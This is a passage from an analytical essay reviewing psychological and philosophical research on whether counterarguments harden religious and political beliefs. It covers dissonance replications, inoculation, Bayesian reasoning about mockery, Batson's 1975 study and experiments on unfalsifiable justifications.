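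They preferred a combination of the other two explanations, frustrated ambition and an engineering mindset. Engineering is a prestigious degree in the Middle East, and its graduates expected to lead their countries' development. Many instead faced economic decline after the 1970s and governments that gave out jobs corruptly. Evidence from Saudi Arabia supports the role of frustrated ambition, because engineers there could find good jobs and were rare among the militants.

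Gambetta and Hertog suggest that engineering attracts people who prefer clear answers to ambiguity. In a 1984 survey of male academics in the United States, 46 percent of engineers were both religious and politically conservative, compared with 22 percent of scientists and 11 percent of social scientists. In their later book *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog argue that Islamist and right-wing extremism have more in common with each other than either has with left-wing extremism.

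This resembles Goetz's picture of people who seek "logical closure over beliefs", and he could say that engineers are the people most likely to act on a doctrine's implications. But the evidence does little to show that learning to reason makes them do so. In a 1969 survey of American undergraduates, engineering students were more likely than others to be both religious and conservative, even among students in their first four semesters. Gambetta and Hertog conclude that people with this outlook choose engineering, and the training may do little to change it.

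Other subjects also require careful reasoning, but their graduates did not behave in the same way. Only 23 of the 178 militants had studied medicine, science or a similar elite subject, but among members of non-violent Islamist groups, graduates in those subjects outnumbered engineers by 88 to 59. Saudi engineers also combined technical training with a strict religious upbringing. If that combination were enough, about nine of the 20 Saudi militants should have been engineers, as in the sample as a whole, but only two were. And 34 of the 178 militants had studied Islam, which might have taught them how their tradition limits its harsher texts.

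Even among engineers, only a tiny fraction are militants, so the research can't rule out that a few individuals reasoned their way to violence as Goetz describes. To identify them, researchers would need to know what the militants believed beforehand and which arguments changed their minds, information that a list of degrees doesn't include.

### Training believers to be consistent

A direct test of Goetz's argument would measure how consistently people apply their doctrine before and after training in reasoning. Researchers could adapt the test of Yudkowsky's proposal by recruiting people raised in a religion and giving a random half of them a course on finding contradictions and following arguments to their conclusions. Before and after the course, everyone would rate their confidence in the central doctrine and in a list of rules that their scripture contains but their community ignores.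 The list could be limited to harmless rules, such as those about interest and young fruit trees. The researchers should also record people's behavior, since someone can agree that interest is wrong and still keep a savings account.

Suppose that before the course, students' confidence in the Bible averages 80 out of 100 and their acceptance of the neglected rules averages 10. Goetz's argument would gain support if the course left confidence near 80 and raised acceptance to 30, while neither changed in the other group. If confidence fell instead, the students would have resolved the conflict by giving up some of their religion, as Yudkowsky hoped. If both averages stayed the same but more students said that the old rules no longer apply, those students would have reinterpreted the doctrine.

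The missionaries' stories suggest that a course might raise acceptance of the rules simply by drawing attention to passages the students had never read. To test this, the researchers should have some people in each group read those passages and others not. If reading alone raised acceptance, the students would resemble the new converts, whose ignorance of the text had kept them from accepting its rules. Goetz's claim about reason requires a further rise among those who also took the course. He expects only some people to react this way, so researchers who looked only at the average could miss them.

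## How a counterargument could strengthen the belief it attacks

A believer who puts her confidence at 80 out of 100 can stay there by deciding that an objection is worthless, but it is harder to explain how she could rise to 84. Dismissing the objection removes a reason to doubt without giving her a new reason to believe, so something else must explain the extra four points. Psychologists have suggested several possible explanations, and some researchers argue that even a perfectly rational believer could become surer after hearing an objection.

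### Escaping discomfort

The best-known suggestion comes from Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict, and they reduce it by changing one of the thoughts or adding others that support one side. A Christian who meets a historical argument against the resurrection that she can't answer could give up the belief. But if her marriage and most of her friendships depend on it, she may find it easier to decide that the historian is biased. Deciding this only cancels the objection, but if she also recalls prayers that God seemed to answer and spends more time with people who share her faith, she may gather more support than the objection took away.

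Most experiments on dissonance have used induced compliance, in which researchers get people to act against their own attitudes, rather than criticism. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus to write arguments for it. They reminded some students that they were free to refuse, and simply told others to write. Students who write freely can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance, which they can reduce by deciding that the ban is not so bad. The students who were reminded did end up more favorable to the ban than the others, by 2.4 standard deviations, which is three times what researchers usually call a large effect, but each group had only ten students.

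In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants for a similar experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. Students with a choice rated their freedom to refuse at 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.4 for those without one. The reminder therefore made students feel freer to refuse, but it made no difference to their attitudes (d = −0.03).

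Students who argued against their own view ended up more favourable to the policy than students who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26 for those with a choice). They also reported more discomfort. This fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency alone causes dissonance, but the students may instead have been persuaded by their own arguments. Among those with a choice, students who felt more uncomfortable tended to like the policy less, which would be surprising if discomfort caused the change.

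Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that even the students without a choice had felt fairly free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that participants without a choice had rated their freedom even higher in nine earlier studies, which still counted as support for the theory. Many of the earlier studies had between 10 and 25 people per group, too few to measure a modest effect reliably. Sleegers and his co-authors agree that their result does not refute the theory, but they worry that the theory may be hard to refute at all because it allows so many ways to reduce dissonance.

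Induced-compliance experiments are a poor guide to how people respond to criticism, because in them dissonance is supposed to weaken a person's original attitude. Dissonance theory does not predict whether someone who hears an objection will relieve her discomfort by believing more, believing less or thinking badly of the critic.

### Looking harder for faults

A believer might also find new support while thinking about an unwelcome argument. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), the psychologists Edwards and Smith proposed that reading any argument automatically brings to mind some of what the reader already believes about the subject. In their model, she judges the argument straight away if it agrees with those beliefs, but if it conflicts with them, she searches her memory for material that would undermine it, and whatever she finds makes the argument seem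 weaker.

Edwards and Smith tested this on 54 students at the University of Michigan, who had given their opinions on seven issues some weeks earlier. The students read a short argument for each side of each issue, for example that the state should abolish the death penalty because it might execute innocent people, and had to judge how well the conclusion followed, whether or not they agreed with it. On five of the seven issues, students with strong opinions rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent longer reading them. When they later listed their thoughts about some of the conclusions, they raised more objections to the ones they disagreed with. These differences did not appear on the other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks.

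Edwards and Smith did not measure in this experiment whether anyone's opinion changed, but a reader with this bias could easily become more certain after hearing both sides. Suppose she is 80 percent sure of a doctrine, so that her odds are 4 to 1, and she reads one argument that should double the odds and another that should halve them. If she gave both arguments full weight, she would stay at 80 percent. But if she accepts the supporting argument and finds reasons to reject the opposing one, her odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89 percent.

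A critic who offers only the hostile argument gives her no argument for the doctrine to accept, and if she manages to dismiss the objection, she stays at 80 percent. She would harden only if her search turned up reasons for the doctrine that she had forgotten or never considered, and these outweighed whatever remained of the objection. The bias is therefore a better explanation of why a balanced debate might harden people than of why a one-sided attack would.

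Many researchers have found that people judge evidence for their own side more favourably. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, point out that this is often sensible. For example, someone who knows a little medicine should be more suspicious of a study reporting that a herb cured cancer than of one reporting that it did nothing.

### Weak attacks as a vaccine

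In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people could build up resistance to arguments much as they do to a virus, a process he called inoculation. A weak attack shows a person that her belief is open to challenge and gives her practice in defending it, which helps her resist a stronger attack later. McGuire tested the idea on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. He reasoned that people who had never heard such a belief challenged would have no defences, like someone raised in a germ-free environment.

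In a 1961 experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis gave some students arguments for these beliefs and gave others objections with refutations. Two days later, the students read a strong attack. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged about 12.6 when students read no attack and about 6.6 when they read one without preparation. Students who had read supporting arguments before the attack averaged only 7.4, while those who had read the refuted objections averaged 10.3.

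The preparation limited the damage without raising belief above its normal level, but this could still count as hardening. Suppose a clumsy critic leaves a believer's confidence at 80, and a month later a good argument lowers it to 76. If the good argument alone would have lowered it to 70, the clumsy critic has left her six points surer than she would otherwise have been, even though her confidence fell overall. Researchers who measured her belief only once, just after the clumsy argument, would miss this effect.

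In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation and found that inoculated people resisted later attacks better than people who had read supporting arguments or nothing. McGuire had thought that a sense of threat motivated people to prepare, but Banas and Rains did not find that people who felt more threatened resisted significantly better.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to public debate in his essay *The Cowpox of Doubt* (2014), named after the mild disease that protects people against smallpox. One of his examples is the claim that early Christians copied the story of Jesus from myths about the god Mithras. A Christian who looks this up and finds it is wrong may stop taking atheists seriously and pay less attention to one with a better argument. Alexander was more concerned about a general immunity to doubt. He thought people who spend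 their time refuting homeopaths and moon-landing conspiracy theorists come to see error as something obvious that happens to fools, and so become less willing to doubt themselves on difficult questions.

The comparison with McGuire's experiments is loose. McGuire and Papageorgis supplied the refutations, whereas a Christian who hears about Mithras has to find her own, and if she doesn't look it up, she may believe the story. Their students had also probably never heard anyone attack toothbrushing, but most adult Christians in Western countries have heard objections to Christianity. A teenager from a sheltered religious community is more like those students, and the warnings about plausible critics that Dawkins described could inoculate her. Alexander gives no data on whether bad atheist arguments protect believers against good ones. An experimenter could test this by giving some believers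 the Mithras argument a week before a stronger one.

### Gaining certainty by resisting

A person might also become surer of a belief just from noticing that an attack on it had failed to change her mind. Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty tested this in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002). They gave students at Ohio State University a message in favour of compulsory final exams covering a student's whole field of study, and asked them to argue against it. All the students received the same arguments, but some thought they were strong and others thought they were weak.

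The students opposed the exams about as much as before, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain of their opposition. Those who thought the arguments were weak were no more certain than before. Tormala and Petty's explanation is that people take their resistance to a strong argument as a sign that their view is probably right, but see little significance in resisting a weak one. A churchgoer who thinks she has answered a famous atheist could reason the same way, and her rating might rise from 80 to 84 without any new evidence for her doctrine.

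A believer who resists an argument could also lose certainty. In experiments published in 2006, Tormala, Petty and Joshua Clarkson found that people who thought they had resisted an argument badly became less certain, even when their attitudes stayed the same. A believer who answers an argument with a reply she knows is poor might therefore become less sure of her belief while appearing unmoved.

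Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers and concerns a university policy that few students would have thought about before. The students also argued back because the experimenters asked them to, and a devout believer may be less inclined to argue.

### Beliefs as possessions

In 1986, the psychologist Robert Abelson compared beliefs to possessions. People talk about acquiring, holding and losing beliefs, and they may be as attached to a belief as to a house they have lived in for years. If so, they may take criticism of the belief as a personal insult.

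Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) tested a related explanation in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*. They argued that people resist evidence against a cherished belief because giving it up would mean losing part of their identity and self-respect. If so, people should become more open to the evidence when they have just been reminded of something else they value about themselves. Psychologists call such a reminder a self-affirmation.

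In the first experiment, 72 students with strong views on capital punishment thought they were taking part in a study of memory. Half wrote about times when a quality they prized, such as their sense of humour, had made them feel good about themselves, which is a form of self-affirmation. The others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the previous 48 hours. Each student then read a fake but persuasive scientific report that opposed their position. The students who had written about themselves were more persuaded by it, and a second experiment had a similar result. In a third, on abortion, self-affirmed participants were more critical of the debater on their own side and less confident in their own attitudes.

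These results are hard to explain with the simplest version of dissonance theory, because remembering that one is funny does not reconcile one's views on capital punishment with a report that contradicts them. But the effect may not be reliable in politics. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together studies by several research teams. The teams used various versions of the exercise and consistently found that it had little effect on political attitudes or factual beliefs.

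Even the original findings support only the claim that identity causes resistance. All 72 students in the first experiment read the hostile report, so Cohen and his co-authors had no comparison group and could not tell whether the report had hardened anyone's views or had just persuaded some students less than others. A threat to identity could harden beliefs if people defended themselves by declaring their belief more strongly, though on Van Leeuwen's theory the stronger declaration might only express loyalty.

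### When an attack counts in a belief's favour

An attack on a belief can also be evidence for it, so hardening may not be just a quirk of psychology. Many religions tell their followers to expect opposition. The second letter of Peter, for example, warns Christians that scoffers will come in the last days.

Suppose a believer is 90 percent confident in a doctrine that predicts mockery. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that people will mock her if the doctrine is true and a 50 percent chance if it is false. When they do mock her, Bayes' rule gives

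P(true, given mockery) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.72 / 0.77 ≈ 93.5 percent.

Given her assumptions, she is right to become surer. But the same assumptions also tell her what to think if nobody mocks her:

P(true, given no mockery) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.23 ≈ 78 percent.

The possible fall is much larger than the possible rise because she already expected mockery, with a probability of 77 percent. If we weight each result by its probability, they average out to the confidence she started with:

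0.77 × 93.5 + 0.23 × 78.3 ≈ 90.

A believer who is 90 percent confident might rise to 93.5 percent when people mock her but stay at 90 when they leave her alone. Before either happens, she can work out that her confidence will average about 92.7 percent afterwards. She expects to become surer before she has any evidence to justify it, so she is not updating rationally. This mistake would be easy to make, since people remember being mocked but rarely notice a week without mockery.

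The philosopher Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, states the general rule that, in the standard Bayesian account, a person's present opinion must match her estimate of her future rational opinion, so she can't predict which way she will move. Statisticians call this the martingale property. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst notes that people's political opinions often shift in predictable directions. He thinks that such shifts can be rational and that the standard account is too strict. But defending the believer in this way would take more than the fact that her doctrine predicted mockery.

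Her conclusion also depends on how often people mock false doctrines. If she put the chance of being mocked for a false doctrine at 90 percent, being mocked would lower her confidence to about 89 percent. Followers of religions she considers false are often mocked too, so she should not assume without checking that true doctrines attract more mockery.

The quality of the critic's argument also matters. In the original example, mockery multiplies the odds in favour of the doctrine by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, raising them from 9:1 to 14.4:1. If the person mocking her also makes a good point that should halve the odds, they drop to 7.2:1. She ends up about 88 percent sure, down from 90 percent, even though her doctrine predicted that someone would attack it.

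The same reasoning could justify the increased certainty of the students who resisted an argument they thought was strong. If compulsory exams were a good idea, a capable advocate would probably have made a convincing case for them, so an unconvincing case is some evidence that they are a bad idea. But the students would then have to become less certain whenever a capable advocate did make a convincing case. A failed argument from someone who was unlikely to argue well should hardly affect their certainty.

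### Drawing opposite conclusions from the same evidence

Jern and colleagues use a chess game to show how the same evidence can move two rational people's beliefs in opposite directions. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished game between Smith and Jones and agree that White is winning. If Alice thinks that Smith is playing White and Bob thinks that Jones is, she will become surer that Smith is the better player and he will become surer that Jones is. Both responses are rational because what the position implies about the players' skill depends on who is playing White, and Alice and Bob disagree about that.

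Jern and his co-authors suggest that a similar disagreement might explain the results of a 1975 experiment in which Daniel Batson gave religious and less religious people a story that undermined Christianity. Someone with a Christian outlook may expect followers of the true faith to be challenged often, while someone with a secular outlook may think that if Jesus were the son of God, his followers would rarely be challenged. With the probabilities in their example, a challenge raises the Christian's confidence that Jesus is the son of God from 82 percent to about 87 percent and lowers the sceptic's from 18 percent to about 14 percent.

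They offer this only as a possibility that the experiment does not rule out, and one of their assumptions seems unlikely. They assume that someone with a secular outlook would put the probability of such challenges at 1 percent if Jesus is the son of God. Few sceptics would agree, since the New Testament describes the first Christians facing fierce opposition.

Jern and his co-authors invented a medical problem to control people's background assumptions, and gave it to 417 people. A patient had one of four diseases, two of one type and two of another. Participants saw how common each disease was, then saw two conflicting test results. For some participants, one result indicated a common disease of the likelier type and the other a rare disease of the less likely type. The result indicating the rare disease was probably wrong, so these participants had good reason to become surer of the type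 they already favoured.

Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43 percent became surer, compared with 22 percent of a control group whose results indicated only the type of disease. Among participants who were not asked that question, the most common reaction was to become less sure. People were therefore more likely to become surer when they had good reason to, but many who had good reason did not.

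In 2025, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*. When the evidence justified more confidence, 45 percent of people became surer, again more than in the control group (31 percent). But the average change in certainty was almost the same in both groups (d = 0.05), whereas an ideal reasoner who began at 65 percent would have risen to 83. When the evidence justified less confidence, people lowered theirs substantially (d = −0.86).

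Their second experiment, with 1,206 people, had much the same result. Telling some participants that one answer would mean higher taxes for them had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs. People's answers best matched those expected of a reasoner who can keep only two possibilities in mind at once. Participants' beliefs hardened less than they should have, but the beliefs were about an invented disease or a problem with soil acidity, which is unlikely to matter to anyone as much as a religion does.

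### Rejecting arguments one cannot answer

A believer might reason that her doctrine is true, so any evidence against it must be misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence. The philosopher Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, calls this Kripkean dogmatism, after Saul Kripke, who came up with the puzzle. Gilbert Harman explained that the reasoning fails because new evidence may take away her justification for believing the doctrine, and then she is no longer justified in calling the evidence misleading. The reasoning would also make her beliefs depend on luck. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, she would side permanently with whichever one she happened to consult first.

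Kelly is more sympathetic to people who examine unwelcome arguments with extra care. He imagines Socrates arguing that people have immortal souls to his companion Cebes, who is sure they do not. If Cebes rejects the argument just because he disbelieves its conclusion, he is a dogmatist. But if his disbelief leads him to study the argument so closely that he finds a real flaw, he has as good a reason to reject it as anyone else who found the flaw.

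People also look harder for other explanations of facts that seem to count against their beliefs, and Kelly defends this too. Scientists work hardest on observations that their accepted theories can't explain. A good alternative explanation can properly reduce the support that a fact gives to a hypothesis. Darwin's theory, for example, reduced the support that the features of living things gave to the idea that God designed them.

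But someone who looks for flaws and alternatives mainly on one side will end up with lopsided evidence. Kelly compares her to a person who hears about a man called Leopold only from an informant who reports the bad news and withholds the good. That person can reasonably think badly of Leopold until she learns what the informant is doing. Similarly, Kelly thinks that people who have never heard of this bias can reasonably trust their conclusions. People who have read about it should lower their confidence in any belief that the bias has probably favoured.

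Kelly thinks a careful person can sometimes be right to reject an argument even when she has looked for a flaw and found none. For example, the ancient philosopher Zeno argued that motion is impossible. His contemporaries were justified in thinking he had made a mistake, although they probably lacked the mathematics to identify it.

Alexander makes a broader case for this in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books rearrange ancient history, and finding him convincing. He then found Velikovsky's critics convincing too, until he read the replies to them. He concluded that a skilled writer could persuade him of almost anything on subjects he didn't know well. If false arguments seem as convincing to him as true ones, his being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep his earlier opinion.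 He thinks many people ignore clever arguments by habit, and that this protects them from cranks and swindlers.

By Bayes' rule, an argument that is equally likely to seem convincing whether or not its conclusion is true should leave the odds unchanged. A believer who hears an objection she can't answer can therefore be justified in staying at 90 percent confidence, but not in rising to 93.5 percent. This reasoning also applies only if she can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Most people can to some extent, at least on familiar subjects, so a convincing argument should move them a little toward its conclusion.

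The policy works best for someone who has a better guide than her own judgment. A reader who can't evaluate Velikovsky can defer to historians, but on religion she would first have to decide whose expertise to trust. If everyone kept the opinion they started with, a Baptist in Texas and a Muslim in Cairo would each keep the religion they grew up with, and at least one of them would be wrong. To be consistent, the Baptist would also have to ignore clever arguments for Christianity. If such arguments helped make her 90 percent sure, she should now be less sure.

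## Experiments that confront believers with disconfirming reports

In 1975 the psychologist C. Daniel Batson published the experiment that comes closest to observing religious believers harden in their beliefs. He studied 50 girls in the youth programme of a Presbyterian church in central New Jersey to find out whether a refutation would make them surer of their beliefs, as Festinger and his colleagues said often happens with committed believers.

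The girls declared publicly whether they believed in the divinity of Jesus. Batson then gave them an invented news report about the origins of Christianity that seemed to prove Jesus was not divine. The report had little effect on believers who rejected it, but those who accepted it as true ended up believing more strongly than before. *Rational processing or rationalization?* (2012), a blog post by an opponent of animal experiments that borrows the title of Batson's paper, quotes his warning to anyone who tries to make a believer face the facts. Batson wrote that such a critic may be "damned if he does and damned if he doesn't", because the believer will either dismiss the facts or accept them and become more fervent.

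This result is strange because a girl who thinks the report is true, and sees that it counts against the divinity of Jesus, has good reason to believe less. Dissonance theory can explain why she might believe more, since she can't relieve her discomfort by dismissing the report. But she may have meant something weaker by "true", for example that a newspaper had really run the story. And a teenager who has just declared her faith in public may give a higher rating the second time to show that she stands by it.

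### Problems with Batson's experiment

Batson could not control which girls believed the alarming report about Jesus, and those who did probably differed from the others in other ways. They may have been more trusting of adults or less settled in their faith, and either could affect how their answers changed from one questionnaire to the next. Batson also had no comparison group of believers who read something harmless, so he could not tell how much their ratings would have changed without the report.

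The group that matters was also small. Batson's 50 girls fell into three groups: unbelievers, believers who rejected the report and believers who accepted it. An even split would have put about 17 in each. Researchers comparing two groups of that size have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the effect Coppock reports for a typical political message. Effects found in studies this small are often overestimates.

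Regression to the mean could have produced some of the rise. For example, the believers might have averaged 80 on a 100-point scale, while those who accepted the report averaged only 70 the first time, because girls who felt unsure that day were more likely to believe it. Even if the report had no effect, the girls who accepted it would then average 71.5 the second time if the question was reliable (*r* = 0.85), or 76 if it was unreliable (*r* = 0.40). If they had started above the other believers, regression would have lowered their scores, and Batson would have underestimated the hardening.

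A ceiling effect could have exaggerated the contrast between the two groups of believers. The girls with the strongest belief changed least, but if they were already near the top of the scale, their scores had little room to rise. In that case, the small change doesn't show that rejecting the report kept their belief from hardening.

Batson concluded that the more people proclaim a conviction in public, the less free they are to change it. To test that, he would have needed to ask a randomly chosen half of the girls to state their belief in private. The girls' public declarations may have mattered a great deal, but their age, their church or the story they read may have too.

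Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment in the half century since. A better version would give half of the believers, chosen at random, an unrelated article. It would also vary how trustworthy the disconfirming report looked, for example by attributing it to a respected Bible scholar in some copies and to an anonymous pamphlet in others. The researchers would then not have to rely on comparing girls who happened to believe the report with those who didn't.

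### Distress and how believers relieve it

In the 1997 paper *By faith alone*, Christopher Burris, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Ryan Tarpley studied the discomfort that is supposed to drive hardening. They had believers read about a tragedy that prayer had not prevented. Believers who had the chance to affirm their faith reported less distress than those who did not.

This gives believers a motive to affirm their faith when something threatens it, which is one step in the dissonance explanation. But a believer who is 80 percent sure that God watches over people may comfort herself by repeating this after reading a terrible story, and still be 80 percent sure. A tragedy is also upsetting in itself, so religious words may console her even if the story raised no doubt about God.

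Yousaf and Gobet, in *The emotional and attitudinal consequences of religious hypocrisy*, found something similar without presenting any evidence against religion. They made 206 people feel like hypocrites for recommending religious practices that they had not recently kept up to their own satisfaction. These people felt more guilt and shame than a control group, and in a second experiment a religious self-affirmation exercise removed the guilt. The conflict was between people's faith and their conduct, and someone can feel ashamed of praying too little without doubting their faith.

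Some of the distress may arise because doctrines protect people from thoughts of death. *Successfully challenging fundamentalist beliefs results in increased death awareness* (Friedman and Rholes, 2007) reports the finding stated in its title. If losing an argument about the Bible makes fundamentalists think about dying, they have a reason to avoid the next argument, regardless of how losing affects their confidence.

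### Turning to reasons that nobody can test

A believer could also respond to an unwelcome fact by changing her reasons for the belief. Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (2015), which reports four experiments on religion and politics. A claim is unfalsifiable if no observation could show it to be false.

In the experiment that most resembles Batson's, 117 Canadian students who were all at least slightly religious read about the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. Half read an article that, according to Friesen, argued that the particle eliminates society's need for God. The other half read that the discovery was consistent with religious belief. After filler tasks to disguise the study's purpose, the students rated how important various reasons were to their own belief in God.

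According to Science on Religion's *When being unfalsifiable is a good thing*, seven of the ten reasons were hard or impossible to test, including the claim that living a moral life would be impossible without God. The testable reasons included the claim that historical and archaeological evidence shows God intervening in the world. Highly religious students who read the threatening article gave the untestable reasons more importance than those who read the reassuring one. Campbell and Friesen note in Scientific American's *Why People "Fly from Facts"* that less religious students did not show this difference.

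Accounts of the experiment disagree about whether ratings of the testable reasons changed. Science on Religion reports no change, while Patheos' *Why are unfalsifiable beliefs so attractive?* (2014) says highly religious students rated both kinds of reason higher after the threat, with the larger rise for the untestable ones. On either account, these students relied more on morality without abandoning the archaeological evidence, which is a milder reaction than the flight from facts in Campbell and Friesen's title. Patheos adds that the less religious students found both kinds of reason less compelling after the threat. If so, the article moved the two groups apart, and some of the least committed believers may have taken its argument seriously.

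A believer can come to see a reason as more important without believing more strongly. Suppose she starts at even odds and has two independent reasons for believing in God, an archaeological find and the idea that morality depends on God. If she thinks each one doubles the odds, her odds become 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Then a critic convinces her that the find is a forgery. If she gives the moral reason the same weight as before, her odds drop to 2 to 1, or about 67 percent, but she can truthfully say that morality is now her main reason. If she decides that the moral reason alone quadruples the odds, she stays at 80 percent. Her belief hardens only if she gives the moral reason more weight than that. Researchers who asked only about her reasons would see a shift towards morality in each case, and could not tell whether her belief had weakened, stayed the same or strengthened.

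The shift can also be a reasonable response. A discovery in particle physics has little to do with whether people need God to be good, and a Christian who never based her faith on physics might say so more firmly after reading an article that assumed she did. Friesen and his colleagues acknowledged another possibility, that threatened people cling to their religion's central beliefs because they are central, and those beliefs happen to be untestable.

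Their political experiment makes that less likely. They gave 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage supposed scientific findings about how children of same-sex couples turn out. People on both sides were more inclined to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the findings went against them, and a matter of fact when the findings favoured them. This shift is hard to explain if one of the two descriptions was central to people's views all along.

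This is close to Popper's immunizing stratagem, except that the participants reclassified the question and did not have to reinterpret the doctrine. Reclassifying the question also protects the belief from future evidence. An opponent of same-sex marriage who has decided that it is purely a moral question no longer needs to read studies of children. But the researchers asked only once, and people who call something a moral question in an experiment may go back to citing statistics when the next favourable study appears.

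### Telling people that God can or can't be tested

Friesen and his colleagues also tested whether untestability makes religious belief stronger. They gave 103 Americans, whose religiousness ranged from moderate to high, one of two stories in which an invented physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discussed science and God. In one story he said that science would never be able to settle whether God exists, and in the other he said that one day it might. Among highly religious people, those who read the first story reported stronger belief, for example that God was looking out for them, than those who read the second. The more moderate believers did not differ in this way.

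The researchers describe this as an advantage of untestable beliefs, which believers can hold with more conviction. *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications* (Fradera, 2015) describes the same result as religious people wavering when they hear that science might one day settle the question. The experiment can't show which description is right, because it had no comparison group that read neither story. Suppose belief averaged 84 in the group that read the question was untestable and 80 in the group that read science might settle it. If similar people who read nothing would have averaged 80, the story about untestability strengthened belief, but if they would have averaged 84, the prospect of a test weakened it.

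Fradera takes the result as counting against the idea that devout people are indifferent to evidence, since even the possibility of future evidence unsettled them. Percival and Talmont-Kaminski would both expect this. The researchers think religious conviction rose after the first story, but that story barely criticized religion. The physicist in it gave no argument against God and said that nobody would ever have a conclusive one.

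The remaining experiment, with 179 Americans, suggests that drawing attention to facts can moderate people's opinions. While Barack Obama was president, the researchers reminded about half of the participants that anyone could check parts of his record, such as job creation. They then asked everyone to rate his performance in five areas. The reminder narrowed the gap between his supporters and opponents by about 40 percent, even though participants did not have to look at any figures. Opponents softened their criticism and, to a lesser extent, supporters softened their praise.

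There seems to be no published replication of these four experiments, and a related finding about threats and belief in God failed to replicate. An influential earlier paper had reported that people who feel they have lost control over their lives become more inclined to believe in a God who controls events. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers, Kay and colleagues, 2018) repeated that experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found moderate to strong evidence that the threat had no effect on belief in a controlling God. Losing a sense of control is different from reading that physics has made God unnecessary, but the failed replication is a reason to be careful with experiments in which a short text is supposed to change something as stable as religious belief.

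### Contradictions that believers can check

The girls in Batson's study had to decide whether to trust a newspaper. Other researchers have used evidence from the Bible, which conservative Christians can hardly dismiss as an invention. The four Gospels give different accounts of the resurrection, disagreeing, for example, about which women went to the tomb and whom they met there.

In *Dogmatic Behavior Among Students* (2002), university students who believed that the Bible came word for word from God, without error or contradiction, read the four accounts. Those who scored highest for dogmatism on a questionnaire still insisted that the Bible contained no contradictions or inconsistencies. They showed resistance, but they could hardly have moved further in the same direction because they already believed the Bible had no errors.

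Frederickson and Winter (2023), in *Changing One's Mind*, gave the same four accounts to moderately conservative students at a Christian university and got a very different result. Among students who had first said that the Bible contained no inconsistencies, 92.5 percent altered their belief. Some may have guessed from the conflicting accounts what the researchers wanted. But people's answers don't ordinarily vary enough to explain a change this large.

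The two results are compatible if the most dogmatic students in 2002 were a minority with unusually firm views. Together they suggest that most believers will give up even a sweeping claim about scripture when they can see the problem for themselves. But a student can admit that Matthew and John disagree about the tomb and remain just as sure that Jesus rose from the dead. To find out whether this admission weakens other beliefs, researchers would have to ask about the resurrection as well, and preferably ask again some months later.

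### An afterlife and unanswered prayers

Simpson (2018) recruited people who believed in life after death and gave all of them arguments against it. The surer they were beforehand, the less convincing they found the arguments, and the correlation was strong. The study, *Self-Construal, Mood, Nationality, and Openness to Evidence against the Afterlife*, was an undergraduate thesis at Douglas College in Canada.

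One would expect this resistance, and on Kelly's view part of it may be reasonable. But Simpson measured how convincing people found the arguments, so he did not show that anyone's belief grew stronger. The same correlation could appear if every participant had become a little less sure of an afterlife and the firmest believers had lost the least confidence.

Simpson also tried to make people more open-minded. He used questionnaires to encourage some to think of themselves as rational and others as fallible, and showed videos to put them in a good or a bad mood. Neither the questionnaires nor the videos made a significant difference overall. But thinking about their own fallibility led Westerners to rate the arguments as less convincing, perhaps because it threatened their self-image, which would fit the idea behind self-affirmation. Simpson had not expected this result, so it needs to be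 tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

Believers also meet apparent evidence against their religion in everyday life, for instance when they pray for something and don't get it. In the first of three studies in *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers*, Hong, Zhang and Wang (2025) asked believers in China to read about a devout person of their own religion who prayed for a place at a particular school, for a mother's recovery from cancer or for a father's safe return from a business trip. Sometimes the prayer succeeded and sometimes it failed. The participants then predicted how the person's belief would change, on a scale from −3 (definitely decrease) to +3 (definitely increase).

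The 44 Christians predicted small falls after failed prayers. The average predicted change was −0.39 when the person did badly in the exam and −0.67 when the father died in a plane crash. For the two stories about cancer, the predicted falls were too small to distinguish from no change. People who worshipped local deities also predicted slight falls. Non-believers, who read about Christians, predicted much larger falls in a Christian's faith than the Christians did.

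In every story, the 84 Muslims predicted that belief would rise after a failed prayer, though less than after a successful one. Hong and his colleagues link this to the Islamic teaching that hardships are tests from God. This teaching does seem to lead believers to count a failed prayer as evidence for their religion rather than against it, much as a teaching that predicts mockery can lead them to count mockery as evidence for it.

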